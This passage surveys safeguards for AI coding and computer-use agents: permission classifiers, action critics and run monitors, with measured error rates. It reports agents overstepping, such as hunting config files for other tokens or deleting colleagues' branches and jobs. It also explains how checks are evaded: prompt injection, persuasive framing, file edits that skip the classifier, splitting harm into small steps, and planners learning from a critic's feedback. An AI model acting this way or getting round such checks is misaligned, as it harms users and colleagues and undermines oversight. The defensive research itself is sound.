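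Two more cases from Anthropic's incident log show how much the two ideas can differ. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A working token would have helped with the task, but it might have been meant for a different purpose. In the other case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised cancelling a job, but possibly not that one, which could have belonged to somebody else.

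Anthropic's current configuration guide applies the distinction as an order of precedence. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's environment. Soft rules block destructive actions, such as force-pushing over a branch's shared history, unless a listed exception applies or the user's message describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" lifts the block on force-pushing, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

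### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic measured the March version on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts at data theft | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

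The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's wrong blocks, but it also allows about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a filter that blocks one harmless call in 12 would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

The 17% miss rate is the most important of these numbers and the least certain. It comes from nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that Anthropic's staff refused when the agent proposed them or flagged afterwards. Anthropic used the same test set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so both miss rates may be higher on new cases.

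### What the user's messages contribute

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as a standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

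Anthropic also compared three versions of the classifier's input. With the whole transcript, including the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the verdict more. For example, an agent can write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and this may lead the classifier to allow the action. Removing that text improved the results, and Anthropic released that version.

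The third version also removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls. It missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, so we know the direction of the effect but not its size. A list of dangerous actions can flag a remote deletion without any knowledge of the user, so in this design the model of the user's intent mainly decides which flagged actions to allow. When the model gets intent wrong, the filter usually allows a flagged action it should have blocked. This is a real harm, but it leaves the user no worse off than having no filter would.

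Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same effect by accident in an independent test reported in *Ajar*. To learn which calls auto mode would permit, they had to get the agent to propose each one. When they put the instruction to propose a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. They had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to get verdicts on the calls themselves.

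Language models can apply written permissions well. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built scenarios that keep the operation fixed and change only the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, is legitimate under an active delegation and forbidden once somebody has revoked it. Of eight reviewers, two judged all 160 test cases correctly: Qwen3.5-27B and a purpose-built safety model, GPT-OSS Safeguard. Three others always gave a usable answer but allowed some forbidden operations and blocked some legitimate ones. A filter for harmful content, which does not take permission into account, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. The perfect scores suggest that auto mode's errors come less from misapplying permissions than from misjudging what a short, informal message permits.

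### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on that problem in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four chores: deleting stale branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many items it might cover, and whether the environment is low-risk or high-risk. For each prompt, a fixed policy lists the items the user authorised. The other items often resemble these, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same number. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode in April 2026 and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

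Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81%). Only 91 of the 142 reached the classifier, which let through 64 of them (70%). The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it judged. On branch deletion, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

The whole system did little to improve outcomes on these tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts in production. The safe completion rate on branch tasks stayed at 25%.

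Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured accidents in ordinary work, while AmPermBench is designed with authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Their study covers one model, with one run per prompt, in simulated environments. A language model made the judgements, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44.

The two sources also define authorisation differently. AmPermBench counts "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" as permission to cancel that job. Auto mode's prompt instructs the classifier to be conservative with vague remarks, so the classifier may have been following its instructions in some of its 22 wrong blocks. The misses are harder to explain this way, because a classifier that interprets consent narrowly should have caught more of them.

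### Missing context

A classifier that receives no tool output often can't determine where a target came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned it, the agent may have found the job in a list or invented the name. Anthropic still withholds tool output from its classifier because attackers can plant instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. The *ToolFence* judge receives a label for the origin of each value, which partly solves the problem of tracing a target.

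Since the launch, Anthropic has been adding specific facts to the classifier's input instead of restoring the whole transcript. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. Before a push, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public. Some of these additions came from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is decent evidence that a lack of context had caused many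 of the misses.

Even less context is available outside software projects. Sharma and colleagues tested auto mode on 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment after reading a landlord's notice. For each task, they generated calls that the task didn't require and weighted them by harm, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four other defences allowed between 8% and 13%. But it refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that the agent was entitled to make for the tasks, while the others refused between 5% and 40%. It lowered the agent's task completion by 3.4 percentage points, while one of the other defences lowered it by as much as 46.

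The 30% figure somewhat overstates the risk, since a call can be unnecessary without being something the user would object to. Sharma and colleagues also presented each call without the calls that came before it, so the classifier had less to go on than in normal use. Still, the overall result matches Anthropic's own numbers. Anthropic set up auto mode to interrupt rarely, and it misses actions it should block as a result.

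### Actions the classifier never judges

In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of these, 51 were unauthorised, and all of them ran. They happened because the project folder contained files that recorded the state of the jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool available to it and wasn't evading anything.

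Their simulated setup probably made this more common than it is in practice, because the usual commands were sometimes missing. But real projects do contain files that control live systems, such as server descriptions that another program reads to decide which servers to create or destroy. The argument that a user can reverse an edit later is weak for these files, because the edit may do damage before anyone looks at it.

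Advance approvals leave a similar gap. A rule that permits a test command may also permit that command with a destructive option added at the end. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds a delay. Rules that match the text of a command can also miss commands they were meant to catch. According to Anthropic's guide, a rule requiring a prompt for commands beginning "git push" won't catch the same push if the agent names the folder first.

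### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

A filter that judges one action at a time has difficulty with harm that builds up over several actions. Auto mode's prompt handles the simplest cases. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the prompt instructs the classifier to judge the script's contents. A chain of commands counts as one action. The March rules also required the classifier to block harmless reads when the transcript clearly showed that the agent was scouting for something forbidden.

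AmPermBench results suggest that small steps still get through more easily. The classifier missed 94% of cases when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it covered a wide range. The mix of tasks explains part of this gap. But Ji and colleagues observed that the classifier rarely blocked a command to delete one named branch belonging to "alice", while it often blocked a command to delete several branches from the server. They concluded that it relies on a rule of thumb that bulk operations are risky. An agent that deletes ten of a colleague's branches one at a time may therefore face less scrutiny than one that deletes them together, although the damage is the same.

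Delegation can also hide harm, because when one agent hands part of a task to another, the instructions appear where a user's request normally would and so look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions as the first agent issues them, while it's still clear that an agent wrote them. It also checks the second agent's full record of actions when that agent returns its work, but can then only attach a warning.

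The hardest cases are those where no step in the record looks harmful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The tool that fetches the files is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The download command looks like routine preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack.

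### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's August article reports several tests that the company ran or commissioned before making auto mode the default. The largest compared the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command had no effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

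People also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review everything the classifier let through would have stopped barely more than the classifier did alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a live database. The planted commands were also obvious, unlike most overeager actions. The study shows that the classifier does better than people who approve actions out of habit, but it doesn't compare the classifier with careful review. In March, Anthropic had said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action.

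Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

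The prompt-injection test had the most striking result but provides the least evidence about the classifier. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with every check switched off, the average success rate against recent Claude models was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, and attackers who adapt to the current ones might do better.

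A filter's effect is easier to measure on a planner that sometimes fails. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer on, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the result.

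### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a classifier only for actions that would reach outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks its commands can access. A second Codex agent serves as the classifier and allows or blocks each of these actions. By default the sandbox has no network access, so the classifier would review a command to delete branches from a server, but not one to overwrite a file in the working folder.

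*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

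Trębacz and colleagues explain that the two roles are separate because training pushes the main agent to complete the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether a particular action should run. OpenAI still watches for attempts by the main agent to game the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

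The reviewer's input is similar to the version that Anthropic rejected. The reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run read-only checks. This gives it context that auto mode lacks, but also exposes it to persuasion and planted text. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving commands.

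OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections across three kinds of attack, and 90.2% when OpenAI also included deletion and tampering, although OpenAI considers many of those misses too minor to block. Comparing the two companies' miss rates doesn't show which made the better choice about inputs, because Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents and OpenAI's 9.7% from constructed ones.

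Codex also lets users give more precise consent by selecting the exact action that was denied and approving one retry. The reviewer then receives the approval as evidence, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. The approval can't be applied to a similar action later. Extending approvals in that way was one of the mistakes Anthropic found in its own classifier.

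### Sandboxes and classifiers

Willison argued in March that coding agents should run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. Those limits apply the same way every time, whereas a classifier's verdicts can vary and an attacker needs only one mistake. He added that auto mode's default exceptions let the agent install any package on a project's own list, including one an attacker has tampered with. By August he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it had allowed 11% of dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

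The usual argument for using a classifier as well as a sandbox is that they reduce different parts of the risk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A sandbox mainly limits the damage, while a classifier mainly lowers the likelihood. A sandbox also can't check whether an action matches what the user meant. For example, a network rule that lets an agent publish its work to the project's server also lets it delete a colleague's branches there.

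Sandboxes also have gaps. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox only around shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run outside it. People also have to configure the sandbox for every new capability, which tempts them to loosen its limits. Because some weaknesses are hard to foresee, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested and tuned auto mode as a further layer of protection.

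Willison's case is strongest for limits that ordinary code can enforce, such as withholding customer data from an agent that doesn't need it. The classifier is most useful for actions the agent must be able to take in some situations but not others, though it also misreads consent most often for those actions.

Adding a second classifier is a less promising way to catch what the first one misses. Jing and colleagues tried this on 1,215 access requests with known correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. When GPT-OSS Safeguard also had to approve each request, the two models together wrongly approved none but denied 171 legitimate requests.

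## Critics that judge a proposed plan and return reasons

When a critic rejects a proposed action, it returns its reasons. The planner uses them to revise the action, and the critic checks the revision before anything runs. A classifier that outputs only yes or no doesn't identify what the planner needs to fix.

Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, measured how much reasons help. Their agent bought the right product in 30% of simulated shopping tasks. Three rounds of right-or-wrong feedback raised this to 36%, while three rounds of feedback in sentences raised it to 48%. On household tasks, right-or-wrong feedback raised the success rate from 65% to 73%, while feedback in sentences raised it to 85%. These gains are probably larger than a real critic could produce, because the model that wrote the sentences was given the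 correct answers.

### When the critic can check for a right answer

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential version of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidate plans. In their design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each step is possible or a trip fits the budget, while soft critics assess qualities such as style and preference. A controller combines their feedback into the next prompt. This feedback ranges from "No, try again" to a list of every fault, and some critics also suggest alternatives.

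GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocks World puzzles, which involve stacking blocks, in one attempt. When an exact plan checker criticised each attempt, the model solved 82% within 15 rounds. On a version with disguised names, it solved only about 10% even with the checker, because it rarely suggested a plausible plan for the checker to accept.

Replacing the exact checker with a language model removed the benefit. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it rejected correct answers and moved on to wrong ones. Those results come from 2023 and 2024 models, and newer models are much better at both solving and criticising. But Kambhampati and colleagues' plans are still guaranteed to be sound because the hard critics are sound, and nobody has an exact test for what a user wanted. An intent model can only be a soft critic,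 so more rounds of revision don't guarantee that a plan matches the user's intent.

### A critic that never sees the page

Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that can shop and fill in forms. It plans from the content of web pages, which exposes it to prompt injection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one of Google's defences, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. After the planner chooses an action, the critic judges whether that action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content.

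If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback so that the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. A variant of the critic checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent visits it.

The isolation makes the critic hard to manipulate. Suppose a product review contains an instruction to message the user's home address to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the planner, but the critic never sees the review and only has to compare sending a message with the user's request to buy a T-shirt.

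However, some requests can't be understood without the page they refer to. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list includes paying the electricity bill. A critic that knows about the request and the payment but not the list would have trouble telling this payment from theft. Parker accepts that Chrome's critic has less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. The critic is also not the only check, because Chrome tries to get the user's permission before making payments or sending messages.

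The protection also depends on where the metadata come from. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) finds that the confirmation messages agents show to people often contain text that the language model wrote or copied from labels on the page. An attacker can influence both. A delete button labelled "Continue" could mislead a critic in the same way. The paper proposes that the browser work out the real action from the page's underlying structure and check it again just before it runs. Parker doesn't list what Chrome's metadata contain, so it is unclear how exposed the critic is.

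Google gives no accuracy or false-positive figures for the critic in Parker's article or in its newer description (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). Google says in the newer article that the critic instantly vetoes attempts to hijack the agent, but doesn't say how often the critic succeeds. Google also tests Chrome's agent with automated attacks and uses the success rates to guide its engineering, but reports those rates in neither article.

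### A critic that reads the screen

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) gave their critic, DeAction, much more information. DeAction checks agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Such an agent's proposed action may be just a click at a pair of coordinates, which is impossible to judge without the screen. DeAction therefore receives the current screenshot, the user's request, the proposed action and a summary of the earlier steps.

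DeAction first runs a quick check that approves actions that are plainly part of the task, such as opening an email program to send an email. It gives all other actions a longer analysis, in which it looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares it with the request. If DeAction rejects the action, the planner receives the analysis and tries again. In the live tests, Ning and colleagues allowed up to three corrections.

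After each step, a model summarizes the action and its visible effect in about 41 tokens, while a screenshot takes more than 1,000. DeAction detected bad actions more accurately with these summaries than with past screenshots, and took 11 seconds per step instead of 18.

Reading the screen also exposes DeAction to whatever an attacker puts there. In one test, a user wanted a dataset, and the document with the download instructions also told readers to open ten terminals. The agent had already downloaded the file, but it then opened more terminals and downloaded it again. DeAction approved this because the document called for it. Chrome's critic would not have read the document, so the instruction could not have influenced it directly.

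### What counts as an aligned action

Ning and colleagues call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction and not some other instruction, such as one planted on a web page.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. It can reasonably be interpreted as contributing to the user's task, directly or indirectly.

An action can be slow or unsuccessful and still be aligned. Deleting the remote branches arguably fails only the second condition, which depends on what the user authorised.

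To test critics against this definition, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, which contains 2,264 labelled steps from 558 runs. Of these, 1,000 are misaligned. In 562 the agent follows planted instructions, in 210 it does harm through its own mistake, and in 228 it does something irrelevant but harmless. Three people labelled each step, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

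Harmful mistakes were rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers created more. They chose a plausible but unwanted side goal, had an agent carry it out, and inserted the key actions into a normal run. In one example of a typical overeager action, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as requested, then deletes the video to tidy up. The labelling guide favoured "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the user's task, so the benchmark may count some overeager steps as acceptable.

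### Three ways to infer intent

Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with two earlier critics, Task Shield and InferAct. Jia and colleagues designed Task Shield to stop planted instructions. It turns the user's messages into a list of tasks, and a language model scores how much each proposed step contributes to each task, from 0 to 1. Task Shield rejects a step if its scores add up to zero, and returns feedback that identifies the step, explains the risk and restates the user's goals. In Jia and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack from 50% to 70%.

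InferAct, from Fang and colleagues, infers the agent's apparent task from its behaviour, then checks whether completing that task would also complete the user's. In one case, it detected that the agent was about to buy custom-sized blackout shades for a user who wanted shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. InferAct runs only before actions that the developers have marked as critical, such as "Buy Now", and alerts the user to any mismatch. The user then makes the final decision.

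Both tests are poorly suited to overeager actions. Deleting remote branches contributes to a clean-up, so Task Shield's score would probably be above zero. An agent that deletes every old branch, local and remote, has also finished the clean-up, so it would probably pass InferAct's test. DeAction has a better chance of catching the deletion because it predicts the consequences and checks whether the user would want them.

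The table shows how the three critics did on MisActBench with two versions of GPT-5.1. Precision is the share of a critic's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of misaligned steps that it flags.

| Critic | Precision, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Recall, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Precision, GPT-5.1 Instant | Recall, GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 51.4% | 88.8% |
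| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 51.4% | 87.3% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

DeAction catches about as many misaligned steps as the other critics, with far fewer false alarms. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Ning and colleagues had to adapt the older critics to screenshots and used only one of Task Shield's two checks. They also ran InferAct on every step, although its designers meant it for a few critical ones.

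DeAction caught 90% of cases involving planted instructions, 74% of the agent's own harmful mistakes and 68% of irrelevant steps. Its explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. When it correctly flagged a harmful mistake, it named the right type of problem only 49% of the time. A planner that receives the wrong reason may change a part of the plan that was already correct.

None of these critics has a separate test for ambiguity, and Fang and colleagues deliberately used only clear requests. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) adds such a test. Its critic, ProvenanceGuard, requires evidence for the choice of tool, the values given to the tool, and the interpretation of the request. That evidence must come from the request, the tool documentation or the agent's earlier results. If a user asks an agent to "handle" some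 payment requests, the user could reasonably mean either pay them or reject them, so ProvenanceGuard would stop the payment to let the agent ask. The request "Clean up old branches" would probably fail the same test.

Across 11 language models, a simple prompted judge wrongly allowed 44.3% of misaligned runs on one benchmark and 32.4% on another. ProvenanceGuard reduced these figures to 2.1% and 18.7%. It also intervened in fewer of the runs that had completed their task successfully, though still in 13.0% of them, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge.

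### Why most flags may be false alarms

A critic's precision depends on how common misaligned steps are. In MisActBench, 44% of steps are misaligned, and the share should be much lower for a real agent. So the false-positive rate is a better guide to how a critic would perform in ordinary use, and it can be calculated from the published figures.

With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 768 of the benchmark's 1,000 misaligned steps (76.8%). Its precision was 89.9%, which implies about 854 flags in total, about 86 of them wrong. The benchmark has 1,264 aligned steps, so the false-positive rate was about 6.8%.

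If only 1% of an agent's steps were misaligned, then in 10,000 steps DeAction would catch about 77 of the 100 misaligned ones and wrongly flag about 676 of the other 9,900. Only about one in ten of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

The calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same outside the benchmark. They may not, since real work contains many routine steps that are easy to approve. But false alarms also seem common in the live tests, where DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps on ordinary tasks with no attacks. It used GPT-5.1 Instant, which has a higher false-positive rate on MisActBench, about 25%. If 1% of the steps in those tests were misaligned, at most one flag in 16 was right. The share of misaligned steps could be higher, because the agents failed most of the tasks and may have taken many irrelevant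 steps.

A critic can also flag too much because it has higher standards than the user. Fang and colleagues told an agent to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. The agent did so correctly, but GPT-4 Turbo questioned whether it should have sliced the apple first.

### What false alarms cost

A critic with these error rates would be unusable if every flag stopped the agent, because a false-positive rate of 6.8% would produce about three false alarms in a 50-step task. False alarms are much less disruptive when the planner can revise its plan, since it can often find another acceptable step.

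Ning and colleagues tested DeAction with three agents on 50 tasks containing planted instructions, and on a standard set of ordinary computer tasks.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with DeAction | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
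| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The attack results are strong, although each task accounts for 2 percentage points. The ordinary-task results are rougher because the figures without DeAction come from a public leaderboard rather than new runs. Still, an agent whose critic rejected about one step in six completed roughly as many tasks as before. The main drawback was the added time, since checking took 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step.

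DeAction and the planner resolved 78% of the flags through revision, most of them on the first attempt. The critic itself decided whether each revision was acceptable, so this figure doesn't measure how many revisions were improvements. In some cases the planner may have replaced one harmless step with another.

Letting the agent revise its plan doesn't fully offset the harm from false alarms. With Task Shield or InferAct as the critic, OpenCUA-72B completed about 36.5% of ordinary tasks, slightly fewer than with no critic, and 22% of attacks still succeeded. False alarms are also far more burdensome when each one goes to a person, as in InferAct's original design.

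### Judging actions by their predicted outcomes

An action can look harmless and still cause damage a few steps later. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the example of a database update that matches the user's request but silently removes a rule that other services depend on. Madapathi's planner simulates each candidate action three steps ahead and discards any that it predicts will lead to an unsafe state. It then takes the remaining candidate with the best predicted progress towards the goal, or defers if none is left.

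Madapathi tested this in seven artificial systems, each with 10 or 20 variables that affect one another. The agent chose among six actions, and in a quarter of the episodes none was safe. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner using the system's true rules and 1 matches one whose model predicts that actions change nothing. In the smaller systems, a model that learned which variables affect which scored 0.25 and the best conventional model scored 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger systems, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53.

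The experiments include no language-model agents, so they provide little evidence about them. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the original model had learned no connections between variables. The more useful finding is that every other planner did much worse than the one with the true rules, even in small systems that suited the method, and predicting the effects of an action on real software is much harder.

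DeAction made a simple error of this kind when a user wanted help with text alignment. The agent selected all the text and proposed clicking a toolbar button. DeAction predicted that the click would change the formatting and approved it, but the click opened the print dialog.

Predicting outcomes also doesn't determine which ones are bad. Madapathi's systems define safety by a fixed threshold on one variable. For the branch agent, it is easy to predict that the remote branches will disappear but hard to predict whether anyone will mind.

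### What the planner and critic reveal to each other

A planner's reasoning can lead a critic to approve a bad action. DeAction guards against this by receiving none of that reasoning, much as auto mode's classifier excludes the agent's own words. Task Shield reads the planner's messages because it checks them for instructions, in addition to checking tool calls. Jia and colleagues list vulnerability to attacks tailored to the defence as a weakness, since Task Shield relies on a language model to extract and score instructions.

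The critic's feedback can also help the planner get a flawed plan accepted. After a rejection, DeAction sends the planner its previous attempts, each with an analysis of what was wrong. This helps an honest planner correct a mistake, but a planner that searches for whatever the critic accepts can use it to learn which plans will pass.

Less detailed feedback reveals less about how the critic scores actions, but the gap between verdicts and sentences in Fang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it also helps the planner less. Task Shield's reminder of the user's goals is a reasonable compromise, because it directs the planner towards the task and reveals little about the scoring. None of these studies tested a planner that was deliberately trying to learn the critic's criterion, so they don't measure how much each kind of feedback reveals.

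### Good steps and bad runs

DeAction is prompted to judge only the current action, although it can use the summary of earlier steps as context. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that harm can build up through many low-risk steps, but they leave addressing this directly to future work.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether good judgements about single actions make whole runs safer. They added hazards, such as extra files or protected settings, to the environments of ordinary computer tasks without changing the instructions. Each task still had a safe solution, but also an unsafe shortcut that was often easier. The best critic they tested correctly classified 79.9% of 324 separate actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe.

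The same critic made little difference to complete runs. The agent finished 28 of 45 tasks safely with or without it, and unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. This is partly because the critic was much less accurate on actions from these modified tasks, where an unsafe step looks like normal progress.

Kambhampati and colleagues' critics review a complete plan in advance, which could expose a harmful combination of steps. But an agent that works from screenshots usually chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one, so there may be no complete plan to review until the run is over.

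## Monitors that watch a run and raise alerts

A monitor can read a whole run, so it can add up the small deletions that a classifier judges one at a time. It can also use evidence that most classifiers and critics don't use, including the agent's written reasoning and the activity inside its neural network. The agent doesn't wait for the verdict, so a monitor can take minutes to examine a suspicious run, but its alert may come too late.

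### From the log to the halt

Monitoring starts with a log of the user's messages, the agent's actions and their results. A scoring system checks the log for signs of trouble and raises an alert when it finds enough of them. People then review the alert and decide whether to stop the run.

Checking every log closely would be expensive, so OpenAI monitors runs in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the first layer runs on every token the model produces. Later layers check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI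 estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

Staging saves money, but the misses from both layers add up because the second layer checks only the runs that the first one flags. In a hypothetical case where the first layer flags 95% of bad runs and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. The first layer therefore needs a low threshold for flagging runs, like the first stage of auto mode's classifier.

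The most serious alerts, for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, go straight to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A monitor offers little protection if people leave the agent running whenever they are unsure about an alert.

### What a monitor reads

The most flexible monitor is a language model that reads the transcript. It can detect misbehaviour that nobody listed in advance and output an explanation of each alert for a reviewer, but it has to process the whole run, which may be very long.

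Most current agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can clarify an agent's intent when its actions don't. Suppose the branch agent wrote, "The user probably means local branches, but the server ones are stale too," before deleting the server branches. It would then have knowingly exceeded the request rather than misread it. However, a monitor that reads the reasoning could be persuaded by it, a risk that auto mode's classifier avoids.

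A probe is a small classifier that works on activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability:

P(concerning) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted sum in place of the difference between two scores. Since the network has already computed h, running a probe takes very little extra compute. However, it returns a number with no explanation, and only someone with access to the network's internals can use it.

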